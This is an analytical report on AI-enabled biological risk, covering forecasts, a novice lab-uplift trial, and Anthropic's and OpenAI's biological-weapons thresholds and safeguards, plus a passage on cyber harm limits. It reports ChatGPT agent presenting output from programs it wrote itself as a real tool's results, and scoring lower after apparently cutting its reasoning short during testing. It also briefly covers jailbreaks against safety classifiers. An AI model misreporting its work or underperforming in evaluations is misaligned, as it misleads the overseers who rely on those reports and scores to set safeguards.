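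The geometric mean suits forecasts with multiplicative errors, where an expert is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. This is often a sensible assumption for small probabilities. But the geometric mean gives great influence to anyone who is nearly certain that nothing will happen, and a single forecast of zero makes the result zero.

The mean treats each of the five experts as equally likely to be right. There is a good argument for using it to estimate expected harm, since a one-in-five chance that the true risk is 20% already contributes four percentage points. The drawback is that the mean mostly reflects the fifth expert's estimate, which makes up 87% of the total.

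A company that had decided to act at a risk of 1% a year would act if it used the mean, but not if it used either of the other two methods. The same choice affects real surveys. The median of the 77 forecasts was 0.3%, but four answers of 20% would alone have brought the mean above 1%. None of the three methods is correct for every purpose, which is a reason to choose one before seeing the forecasts and to publish the spread along with the result.

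### From a test result to deaths per year

In the institute's study, experts went straight from a test result to a risk. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks that judgement into steps. Righetti wrote the report at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. His model covers one threat, a lone attacker or very small group that makes and releases a virus, and it multiplies six quantities:

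- the number of people with a given level of training;
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory;
- the share who could carry out the rest of the plan without being stopped;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that a release starts an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths;
- the number of deaths if it does.

He estimates these for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. He bases the estimates on past attacks, interviews, surveys and records of natural epidemics. Because every number is uncertain, he runs the model many thousands of times, drawing each number at random from a range, and reports the median result and the spread.

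The second step uses the result of a capability evaluation. Righetti imagines a randomised trial which finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus from 1% to 11%, and a second study in which AI helps graduates write an attack plan that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. On these assumptions, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual probability of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. The probability rises less than the number of capable people because most of the initial risk comes from people with doctorates, who Righetti estimates are ten times as likely as the graduates to attempt an attack. They are already fairly capable, so AI only doubles their success rate.

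Much of that sevenfold increase would come from Righetti's other assumptions rather than from the trial. He also assumes that AI would help the other two groups and that more people would try once success became likelier. If he only raises the graduates' laboratory success to 10%, expected deaths go from about 2,000 a year to somewhat under 10,000. With all his assumptions, they reach 14,000. He considers the effect on motivation plausible but hard to measure, so two people who accept the same trial result could reasonably get different answers from his model.

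Eleven reviewers (six experts and five superforecasters) then made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the web summary of the report, gives 0.1% to 0.6% as Righetti's own conclusion and estimates the harm at about 10,000 expected deaths a year.

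Dividing the extra deaths by the extra probability gives the deaths per epidemic that each estimate implies. For the reviewers, 6,000 extra deaths a year divided by an extra 0.5% chance is 1.2 million.

| Estimate | Annual risk, before and after | Added deaths per year | Implied deaths per epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's full report | 0.15% to 1.05% | 12,000 | 1.3 million |
| All 11 reviewers (medians) | 0.1% to 0.6% | 6,000 | 1.2 million |
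| The six experts among them (medians) | 0.2% to 0.6% | 2,000 | 0.5 million |
| Web summary | 0.1% to 0.6% | about 10,000 | 2 million |

The last row assumes that the 10,000 deaths are in addition to the existing risk. Righetti puts the toll of an epidemic at about 2.5 million, roughly double what his results imply. The figures differ because the 2.5 million is an average over a range from 100,000 to 10 million, which a few enormous epidemics pull upwards, while his "expected deaths" are the median of his simulations. "Expected" usually refers to the mean, which would probably be several times higher because the results are so skewed (1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year for the scenario with AI).

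In the experts' row, the median estimate of risk tripled, but the median for deaths rose by only 40%, from 5,000 to 7,000. Medians for separate questions can come from different people, so together they may not represent any one expert's view.

The reviewers agreed with Righetti more closely as a group than as individuals. For some of the six quantities, one reviewer's plausible range did not overlap with another's. In a larger survey that Righetti drew on, experts and superforecasters both split into two camps over whether anyone already knows of a virus design that could start an epidemic, although some seem to have misread the question. The reviewers' typical range also widened with each step, from a factor of about ten for the number of capable people to a hundred for the risk of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths. They had all read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before answering,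 so the similarity of their medians to his is weaker support for his estimates than it looks.

The model is mainly useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who thinks Righetti's answer is ten times too high has to say which of the six numbers is wrong. Researchers can directly measure the number for the laboratory step.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran such a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published the results in February as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Righetti was on the team.

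The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use LLMs and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

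The conditions favoured the LLM group in some respects. Its members could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. All participants had taken a four-hour course in using LLMs.

Success meant completing all three core tasks. In the LLM group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). This difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

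Hong and colleagues looked for smaller effects by combining the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that LLMs make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate harm, no effect and a large benefit, though the chance of some benefit is about 85% under the model. The team chose this analysis because they saw how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

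The LLM group also had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest on a task that 68.8% of the LLM group and 55.3% of the internet group completed, and the LLM group finished it about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the LLM group than of the internet group reached the step. LLMs seem to have helped people start the work and make more progress, but not finish it.

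Between the second week and the eighth, participants with LLMs came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and that a beginner often can't tell when a model's answer is wrong or what to ask next. On one of the harder tasks, the models often gave incorrect details.

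### Smaller studies in the laboratory and at the keyboard

A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory also found a small difference in favour of AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common, harmless procedure. Three of the five who used OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group and three in the internet group had succeeded. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which would have hidden some of the effect of the AI. In an earlier version of the setup, the model's instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the machines did not have.

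With five people in each group, such numbers prove very little. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies of this kind should stop aiming for statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the trials will always be small. They would rather record in detail where people fail and how they use the AI. Such records would help a company decide which kinds of answer to block, but they are less useful for setting a threshold that depends on the size of the uplift.

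AI makes a much larger difference when the work is done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts the 153-person trial with a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, in which beginners with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. That study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), concludes that LLMs can bring people with limited training up to expert level or beyond. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether to be alarmed if some have mostly seen results like these and others have mostly watched beginners in laboratories.

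The earlier evidence was mixed even for planning. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, describes an experiment by the research organisation RAND in which 45 people worked in teams on plans for an imaginary biological attack. Judges did not score the teams with LLMs significantly higher than those with only the internet. This result doesn't contradict the 2026 study of computer tasks, because RAND used much older models and the two studies measured different things.

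### What the forecasters got wrong

Before the results of the 153-person trial were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
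| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated how well beginners would do and expected LLMs to more than double their success. The trial's designers had expected even higher success rates, and chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% would succeed without LLMs and 40.4% with them.

The superforecasters came closest for both trial groups, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Specialists may forget how hard their routine work is for someone who has never done it. The samples were small and none of the differences between the types of forecaster was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that generalists forecast such trials better.

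The ranking also depends on how accuracy is measured. Going by the medians, superforecasters expected LLMs to double the success rate, while virologists expected it to rise by a third, from 30% to 40%. The virologists' figure is closer to what happened, and very close to the later estimate of 1.4 times. They badly overestimated the beginners but may have judged better how much a chatbot would add, which matters more for a decision about safeguards.

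The forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately had views of the danger fairly similar to the whole group's. The top 15 put the annual risk of a large outbreak at 0.18%, against 0.3% for everyone. (The question covered accidents as well as attacks, and counted any outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.) Those 15 still disagreed widely, with the middle half of their forecasts between 0.01% and 0.725%. Knowing what beginners can do in a laboratory evidently does not resolve most of the uncertainty about the risk, as one would expect given Righetti's other five quantities.

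Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the result and forecast again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of forecasts also became much narrower, which Parry and colleagues take as a sign that the new information built consensus.

That is a better outcome than the eight-week argument about human extinction produced, probably in part because the question was narrower and had a measured answer. But the forecasters saw one another's predictions at the same time as the result. Some may have moved towards the group only because they learned they were far from it, which would bring the forecasts closer together without making them more accurate. The loss of the 12 people who dropped out may also have affected how much the forecasts converged.

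The forecasters also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial found a stronger result. Their median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of people succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. The 1.3% is close to the 1.25% that the first study's experts gave for a world in which half of non-experts could make influenza. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double the forecasters' estimate, because someone would still have to want to attack, avoid arrest and release something that spreads.

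### How much reassurance the trial gives

The case for reassurance is that a test score had looked like a serious warning sign, but a direct test found little evidence of the feared ability. By April 2025 a model could match the best team of virologists at answering questions. That summer, beginners who used that model and similar ones, without the usual filters, were no better at completing the core tasks than beginners who used a search engine. The trial also removed obstacles that real attackers would face. It gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and the materials they needed, and it let them do the tasks separately instead of as one project.

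A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% interval for the difference between the groups, from about 10 percentage points worse with LLMs to about 7 points better. That interval excludes the 10-point improvement that Righetti's scenario requires. The comparison is loose because his scenario involves a whole virus and three months of work. Still, models that add less than 7 points on separate and partly simplified tasks seem unlikely to add 10 on the complete job.

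Only nine people finished, which is one reason not to be too reassured by the trial. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with success so rare, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It would therefore have found no significant benefit 64% of the time if LLMs doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if they had no effect. Dividing 95 by 64 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, which is very weak evidence. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now favour "no effect" by 60% to 40%. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, so the ratio for that comparison is about 3.5.

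This treats the outcome as "no significant benefit" and ignores that the LLM group did slightly worse, so it slightly understates the evidence. But it makes the forecasters' small revision look reasonable, and the 30 who didn't change their estimates were not necessarily being stubborn.

*BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, interprets the trial similarly. It attributes the lack of a clear result partly to the high failure rate in both groups, and takes the gains on individual tasks as a hint that AI may help somewhat. On this interpretation, a company that has to rule out a capability can't use this trial to do so, even though the main result was null.

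The participants may not have got the most out of the models either. Two-fifths of the LLM group never uploaded an image to ask what they were looking at, and some hardly used the models. An attacker with months to prepare might learn to use them better. But more use alone would not necessarily have helped. Only one task had enough successes to check this, and the participants who used LLMs most did not do better on it.

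The larger problem is that most of the sessions took place before GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that a leading model could do, or what might happen once developers combine LLMs with specialised biology tools or automated equipment. The trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners a very large advantage, but it is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which companies now have to make decisions about.

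No public trial appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models, and the September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still uses the 2025 trial as its evidence on laboratory work. When Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what a repeat would find, the median forecast for the LLM group was 7% for a trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030, so they expected slow progress. Forecasters had earlier expected models to match virologists on a test years later than they did, and had then overestimated how much models would help in the laboratory. Having just seen that disappointing laboratory result, they may have lowered their forecasts for a repeat too far.

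A repeat with beginners would also leave out people with doctorates in laboratory biology, who account for most of the risk in Righetti's model before AI adds anything. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that even basic university training may help people gain more from LLMs, because it lets them ask more precise questions and judge the answers. There seems to be no public laboratory trial of how much AI helps trained biologists with work of this kind.

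## Biological weapons thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent that July, both with stronger protections against biological misuse, although neither company had established that its model was dangerous enough to need them. The results of the laboratory trial with beginners did not come out until February 2026, so both companies had to rely on less direct evidence.

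### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025, all its models ran under the baseline, ASL-2. ASL-3 adds defences against persistent attempts at misuse and against theft of model weights by most non-state attackers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires ASL-3 safeguards for a model that reaches CBRN-3, a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, "create/obtain and deploy" these weapons. The next threshold, CBRN-4, covers models that could substantially advance the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state.

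The policy doesn't put a number on "significantly", and whether a model meets the threshold can also depend on the choice between "and" and "or". A footnote in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's report on the decision, gives the threshold as help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons. A model that helps with one step but not another could meet the threshold worded with "or" but not the one worded with "and". Outside testers described Opus 4 as roughly this kind of model.

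Under the policy, Anthropic has to show that a model is unlikely to reach the threshold, even if outsiders find somewhat better ways of using it. If it can't, it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic warned that, for a "substantial period", it might be unable either to show that models were close to the threshold or to rule out the risk.

### How Claude Opus 4 scored

The most direct test was a planning trial, which Anthropic describes in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the company's report on the model's tests and safeguards. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

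The internet-only group scored 25% on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divides the second score by the first and reports an uplift of 2.53. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Opus 4, gave an uplift of 1.70, and the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave 1.53. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

Anthropic's cut-offs for this trial were an uplift of 2.8 or less for acceptable risk and 5 or more for significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was on the acceptable side, but Anthropic judged it too close to 2.8 to rule out the capability. That was reasonable with such small groups. The uplift would have been 2.8 if the internet-only group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, and Anthropic reports a margin of 13 points either side of the 25%.

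The cut-offs themselves are harder to assess. Anthropic attributes them to its "threat analysis", which the system card does not set out. The company concedes that a written plan is a much weaker test than real work, which also takes practical skill, materials and persistence, but says it adopted a similar cut-off for the written test to be conservative. It also says it isn't sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world, and that its best estimates come from a probabilistic model.

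The ratio also compares marks rather than chances of success, so a plan with a fatal flaw could earn two and a half times the marks of another and be no more likely to work. The trial could help to rule out the capability, but its ratio could not have shown that the capability was present, because the upper cut-off was out of reach. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from the other group would have meant an uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gap of 80 percentage points.

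The other tests gave a mixed picture.

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8 or less is acceptable; 5 or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 |
| Two long virology tasks, which the model does by itself | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above it, as Sonnet 3.7 already was |
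| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Beat them on 17 |
| Four sets of general laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

In practice, Anthropic decided whether to rule out CBRN-3 by weighing all the results together, even when they conflicted, and did not treat any one of these cut-offs as decisive. Opus 4 passed the cut-off for ruling the capability in on one virology task, yet Anthropic did not conclude that the model had reached CBRN-3. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64% on the same two tasks, in the middle zone where Anthropic's rule calls for more evaluation. Anthropic still kept that model at ASL-2 because the planning trial and the outside testers both placed it well below Opus 4.

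### Who judged the results and who decided

Specialists from Deloitte spent three days questioning the models to see how far they could help with weapons development. Anthropic asked them to report whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk, and they had no score to apply. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model was qualitatively different from any they had tested before.

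These judgements are less independent than they look, because Deloitte also graded the planning trial, wrote the 33 questions about weapons and helped to develop the virology tasks. If its specialists are wrong about what limits attackers, that mistake could affect several of the results.

Anthropic had to show separately that Opus 4 was below CBRN-4. One bioengineering and biosecurity expert tested the model for two days and thought it unlikely to give other experts a worrying amount of help. On most tasks in a computational biology set, the model also scored clearly below the level that would have raised doubt.

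Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of applying the policy, make the final decision. No outsider has a vote, but before release the two must share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors.

Anthropic also had reasons for the decision besides the tests. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had already decided to give its next top model stronger safeguards, whether or not they proved necessary. The company wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them and expected to need practice in running them.

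The main new safeguard was a set of *classifiers*, separate AI models that read users' questions and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous content. At first they covered only biological weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work reliably on question after question. Anthropic focused on these because the experts it consulted thought an attacker would need help many times over a long period. It also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. They found a few that might have worked, and the company says it fixed them.

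Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. For example, staff need a second person's approval to access the weights, and limits on outgoing data make such large files slow to steal. The ASL-3 standard is not meant to stop state hackers who target the company specifically, or insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights.

### OpenAI and ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent can search the web, operate a browser and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the agent as "High" in biology, a level for models that could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this.

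A month before, OpenAI had predicted in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that its coming models would reach "High" and had placed o3, then one of its leading models, below that level. In July it described its earlier models as "already on the cusp". It treated the new agent differently, reasoning that each recent improvement might look minor if compared only with the previous model, but that together they could move a model across the threshold. Anthropic has a similar worry about one of its own biology tests, and calls the problem "frog-boiling".

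OpenAI's system card doesn't give a numerical cut-off for uplift, and it reports no trial that compared people with and without the agent. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven AI companies, with a trial of this kind, although OpenAI had published one with the older GPT-4 in January 2024. OpenAI mostly compared the agent's test scores with those of human experts, and the scores alone would hardly have justified a new level:

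- On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the agent did no better than earlier models, all of which had already passed the human average of 40%.
- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it beat earlier models but not the median scientist, who scored 42%.
- On questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, every model tested beat a score of 63%, which is better than about four in five experts with doctorates manage, but none reached the 80% that experts achieved by consensus.

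Outside experts found more to worry about. Eight staff members of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that had tested o3 against virologists, tried the agent and thought it was about as capable as o3, but better at tasks that required finding and combining many sources. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that sort, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio considered some of these abilities qualitatively new and particularly useful to a malicious user. But the agent answered none of the 15 virology questions that o3 usually got wrong. When it couldn't install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's results.

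Two of SecureBio's tests also show that a low score can be unreliable. During testing, the agent apparently began to answer after one short step of reasoning instead of a long search. Its scores fell below o3's, but they are weak evidence of what it could do when working normally.

OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use an unrestricted version for three to five hours each. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. Someone inexperienced would still need practical skills and judgement, and the agent's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

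OpenAI's threshold, however, is defined by what a novice can do, while the experts saw the clearest benefit for people with more training. The threshold could therefore miss a model that mainly makes trained people more dangerous. OpenAI's higher level, "Critical", is for help with designing new threats, so neither level covers a trained person who wants to recreate a known one. When the consultancy Signature Science tested for the "Critical" level, none of its experts' sessions reached it.

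OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, assesses the remaining risk and advises on release. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The safeguards OpenAI described in June start with training the model to answer sensitive biology questions only in general terms. Automated monitors check all traffic and block risky answers, and people review suspicious cases. OpenAI can suspend accounts and, in the worst cases, notify the police. Early versions of these measures already protected o3, so reaching "High" changed less for users than they might expect from the label.

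Treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" changed OpenAI's argument for releasing it. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an independent analysis, says the safeguards became "load-bearing" for the first time. OpenAI could previously argue that its models were too weak to be dangerous in this way, but now it had to argue that its safeguards would work. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card used almost identical wording to treat the reasoning version of that model as "High".

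### When to act on a danger nobody has confirmed

Both companies acted on the possibility that a model was dangerous, but neither published a formula for deciding when to do so. Decision theory has a standard one, which needs only the probability that the model is dangerous and how bad each of two errors would be. A *false alarm* means putting strong safeguards on a harmless model, and a *miss* means releasing a dangerous model without them.

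| | The model is dangerous | The model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The company adds safeguards | No error | Cost of a false alarm |
| The company does not | Cost of a miss | No error |

Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. If the company adds safeguards, the expected cost of error is (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. If it doesn't, the expected cost is *p* × the cost of a miss. Adding safeguards is the better choice when

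*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm,

which rearranges to

*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

The right-hand side is the *action point*, the probability above which the company should act. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the action point is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. If a miss is twice as bad, the action point is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or about 33%.

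Experts A and B, from the earlier invented example, put the probability of danger at 17% and 56%. Both would add safeguards if the action point were 1%, but only B would if it were 33%. Their disagreement affects the decision only if the action point lies between 17% and 56%, which means that a miss is between 0.8 and 4.9 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss could mean an epidemic and a false alarm means some blocked questions, the true ratio is probably far higher.

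A and B also disagreed about how much harm a dangerous model would do. A expected 100 deaths, and B expected 10,000. If each applies the rule with their own figure, A would add safeguards only if a false alarm did less damage than about 20 deaths would, while B would add them up to about 12,500. They would make opposite decisions whenever the damage fell between those two figures. Experts who disagree only about the probability can often agree on what to do, but agreement is much harder when they also disagree about how bad a miss would be.

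Under this rule, ruling out a capability also takes strong evidence. Suppose the action point is 1%, and that before the test A put the chance of danger at 2% and B put it at 20%. To bring A down to 1%, a reassuring result would have to be about twice as probable from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. For B, it would have to be about 25 times as probable. The laboratory trial's result was only about 1.5 times as probable if AI gave no help as if AI doubled the odds of success. That would not be enough for either expert, so a company with a low action point can expect to keep acting under uncertainty for a long time.

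Real safeguards don't stop every attack. If they would prevent only half of the harm, the action point in the first case rises from 1% to about 2%. Safeguards can also be reversed. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, that it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. A false alarm that lasts a few months does less harm than a permanent one. Nobody can take back stolen weights or instructions that an attacker has already received. This difference favours acting first and testing further afterwards, as long as the company does reconsider whether the safeguards are needed.

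Neither company has published its estimate of the probability or of either cost, so outsiders can't work out its action point. OpenAI stated the reasoning most clearly in June 2025, when it said it did not think it acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological attack happened before choosing its safeguards.

### From "cannot rule out" to "likely crossed"

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and replaced the biological parts of its old thresholds with two new levels, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's documents, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known weapons and use them, "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

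The new level is close to CBRN-3 but defined more narrowly, since it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and adds the condition about catastrophic damage. The change may be small in practice, because Anthropic's tests in 2025 had already concentrated on the biological threats with the largest consequences.

Anthropic concluded in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model than Opus 4, had probably reached CB-1. It found that the model could give specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time. In 2025, the company had justified its safeguards on the grounds that it could not rule out this level of danger. That uncertainty was now largely resolved, and the important question became whether the safeguards worked.

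The doubt now concerns CB-2, the higher threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that a version of Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached CB-2. Both statements can be true, since a model may speed up skilled people's work on known weapons without helping them invent new ones. But a model could reach the older CBRN-4 threshold by substantially accelerating existing processes, so the same finding might have made it harder for Anthropic to judge that Mythos 5 fell below that threshold.

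Under the new policy, Anthropic also relies less on whether a model has crossed each threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, which it publishes in regular Risk Reports, according to *Section 2* of the same online summary. It concluded that catastrophic risk from Mythos Preview remained low, but acknowledged that this was partly a judgement call because the model had reached the top of many tests.

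### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that the tests were good enough to justify new safeguards. Soon after Opus 4 launched, Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, questioned how Anthropic had reached its conclusion from the tests. The company's own laboratory evidence went against that conclusion. In a small pilot in 2024, some participants had Claude and others had only the internet, and Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped.

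Anthropic answered sceptics in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). It noted that the pilot had only eight participants and used fairly basic procedures. It also found that everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, and suggested that practical know-how might be less of an obstacle than many experts believe. The larger trial of 2025 weakens that suggestion, since only about one beginner in 17 completed its core tasks. But Anthropic's main reply, which doesn't depend on the suggestion, is that biological risk has a low probability and a high impact. The company says its staff disagree about how large the risk is. Under the rule for false alarms and misses, people who disagree about this can still support the same precaution.

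The lack of proof is therefore a weak objection by itself. A stronger objection is that no test can prove a model harmless, so a company could use "cannot rule out" to restrict any model it liked, or decide that it had ruled out the danger whenever safeguards were inconvenient. Sonnet 4's results on the virology tasks show how much room for judgement there is. A published action point would limit that room, because the company would have to state its estimate of the danger's probability and compare it with a number it had already chosen.

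Restrictions on biological information can also hinder legitimate researchers, because much of the information that could help an attacker also helps people who develop vaccines. OpenAI says its default for the general public will "err on the side of caution", and it lists detailed instructions and laboratory troubleshooting as potentially risky, though working biologists are likely to ask for both. Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will sometimes block harmless questions, but says it reduced such errors significantly before launch and expects them to affect only a narrow range of traffic.

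Both companies respond by treating trusted users differently. Anthropic can exempt organisations from some of the blocking after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its usage rules. In June 2025, OpenAI said it was developing rules that would give vetted institutions access to its most helpful models. Exemptions like these reduce the harm done by a false alarm, and so lower the action point. But Anthropic offers them to organisations it already has a relationship with, so a student or small laboratory without one is more likely to have legitimate work blocked.

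NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, judges the trade-off worthwhile in *Risky Business*. It recommends that other developers follow OpenAI in being willing to act without definitive evidence, but also lists questions whose answers will determine whether the safeguards can prevent misuse and still allow beneficial work.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies rewrite their thresholds as their models approach them. On the day Anthropic launched Opus 4, a post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had taken effect that month, and it still did not say what ASL-4 would require. The 2026 version presents capability thresholds in a table of recommendations for the whole industry.

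Anthropic has always said it would revise the policy as it learned more, arguing that nobody can specify in advance the right safeguards for models far beyond today's. Its change log includes a commitment to re-evaluate the thresholds each time it moves to a new set of safeguards. An earlier revision added the threshold for state weapons programmes, so not every change has loosened the rules.

A company has good reason to revise a threshold that measures the wrong thing. But it also benefits if its next model falls below the new threshold, and it may already know roughly how that model performs when it makes the change. Outsiders could judge such changes more easily if the company tested each new model against both the old and new versions of the threshold and published both results.

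## Deriving a cyberattack threshold from expected harm

A company can rewrite its thresholds more easily if it has never said how much harm each one is meant to prevent. Some researchers would first decide how much harm is tolerable, then work back to the capability at which an AI model would cause more than that. Cyberattacks are a natural place to try this because they happen every day, which gives researchers past cases to learn from, and mainly do economic damage, which lets them compare those cases in dollars.

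### Why a harm limit should not settle the decision

Koessler and colleagues recommend working back from a harm limit in this way, using a *risk model* that traces the paths from an AI capability to the harm it could cause. A regulator or company can use the model to find the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and set the capability threshold there. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use safety goals to judge whether power plants need new protective measures.

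Without a common limit on harm, a company that sets each capability threshold separately might unknowingly accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. A harm limit also lets the company choose its own safeguards, so regulators don't have to prescribe measures that may soon be out of date.

But Koessler and colleagues don't think a risk estimate alone should determine where a capability threshold goes or whether a company releases a model, because current estimates are so unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about who might attack and what is vulnerable. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate each step of an attack, to make it harder for a company to steer the total downwards.

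The limit is also a value judgement. Across industries and countries, limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people range from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion a year. Where to set a limit also depends on how many dangers it covers. The US space-launch industry once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers to the public. It later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, so the total risk it tolerated hardly changed.

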